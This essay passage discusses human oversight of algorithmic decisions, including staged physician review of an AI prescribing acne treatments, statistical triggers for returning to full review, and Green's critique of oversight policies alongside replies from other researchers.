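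| Up to the 500th | Review the decisions afterwards |
| After that | Check a weekly sample |

A physician who approves prescriptions in advance can stop a bad one before it reaches the patient, while one who reviews them afterwards can only correct it, perhaps after the patient has used the cream for a few days. That risk is tolerable for most acne treatments, but some are unsuitable during pregnancy, so it still matters how soon a physician reviews the prescription.

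The early stages are good at revealing common errors but can easily miss rare ones. If physicians find no errors in 500 cases, the true error rate is probably below about 0.6%. But if the AI makes a dangerous choice for one patient in 1,000, there is only a 10% chance that the first 100 patients include such a case, and a 39% chance that the first 500 do. The pilot's other safeguard, which restricts the AI to a short list of treatments applied to the skin, may protect patients better against rare errors because it limits how much harm any single error can do.

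Reaching a certain number of patients is not enough reason to relax review, since the physicians might have disagreed with the AI in a fifth of those cases. An organisation using stages like these should also require good results before it moves on, and decide in advance what would send it back:

- **A serious harm that review should have prevented.** Physicians approve everything again until someone has found the cause.
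- **Too many disagreements in the weekly sample.** The organisation checks a larger sample at once and returns to full approval if the problem is real.
- **A new version of the model.** The clean record belongs to the old version, so the new one should repeat at least part of the early stages.
- **A new treatment or type of patient.** Closer review can apply to those cases alone.
- **Poor reviewing.** If physicians fall behind or miss planted errors, a lack of reported problems means very little.

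The second trigger needs a numerical threshold. Suppose physicians check 20 prescriptions a week and normally disagree with 2% of them. If three or more disagreements in a week set off the trigger, there would be a false alarm about once in 140 weeks. If the true disagreement rate rose to 10%, the chance of an alarm would be about one in three each week, so detecting the change would take about three weeks on average. That would be too slow for a riskier drug, and the physicians would have to check more prescriptions.

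Returning to the first stage also takes staff. If the service had grown to 2,000 prescriptions a week and each took five minutes to approve, full review would take 167 hours of physicians' time a week, or more than four full-time jobs. A company that had let those physicians go would have to pause the service, even if its plan called for a return to full review. A regulator should therefore ask who would do this work before it allows the lighter stages.

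### Green's objection and the replies

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks such rules can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found two problems. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies expect of them. Second, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because a promise of human oversight seems to answer objections. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software's supplier can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

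Green proposes replacing reliance on individual overseers with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public could then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval.

Robodebt is a good argument for requiring agencies to publish their justifications. Such a requirement would have made the government lawyers' early advice hard for the agency to ignore, whereas more training for compliance officers would have made no difference.

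The evidence supports human oversight in some conditions. Screeners in Allegheny County corrected many scores that were too low, and Zalando's managers made money with their better overrides. Physicians in the heart-sound experiment improved on the AI once it had broken down, though not while it was working well. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further than Green and argues that the Act relies on human oversight when there is no evidence that it works. That claim is too strong given these results, which are a poor basis either for abandoning oversight or for a law that assumes it works everywhere.

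Defenders of oversight accept much of Green's evidence but reply that organisations can design the role better. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux assumes that overseers are fallible and may have bad incentives. He wants institutions to plan for this, much as democracies do for politicians, for instance by requiring justifications and holding overseers accountable. He also distinguishes people who take part in making a decision from people who correct decisions afterwards, since the two groups need different kinds of help. Utah's physicians have the first role for 100 patients and the second after that.

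*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for an effective overseer: enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant information, control over her own conduct, and intentions that fit the role. These conditions explain failures that a rule about authority and training would miss. For example, a naviHealth case manager might know that a patient needed another week and still recommend ending payment because her job depended on meeting the target.

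The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to do when nobody knows whether the oversight works. Green would keep the algorithm out of use until the agency had evidence. A defender of designed oversight could answer that some evidence comes only from real use. In the Colorado trial, for example, researchers needed 17 months of actual cases to see whether the score helped. Green's approach could allow a limited trial first to gather that evidence.

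His proposal is harder to apply to a private employer, which has no voters to ask, and approval before launch doesn't protect anyone from later changes. Allegheny County's faulty scores, for example, came from a tool that was already in use. A regulator could deal with both problems by making permission temporary. Every year, the deployer would have to show, with planted errors and a random sample of accepted outputs, that its reviewers still catch enough mistakes to justify relying on them. If it couldn't, it would have to fix the review process, restrict the system to uses that are safe without review, or switch it off.
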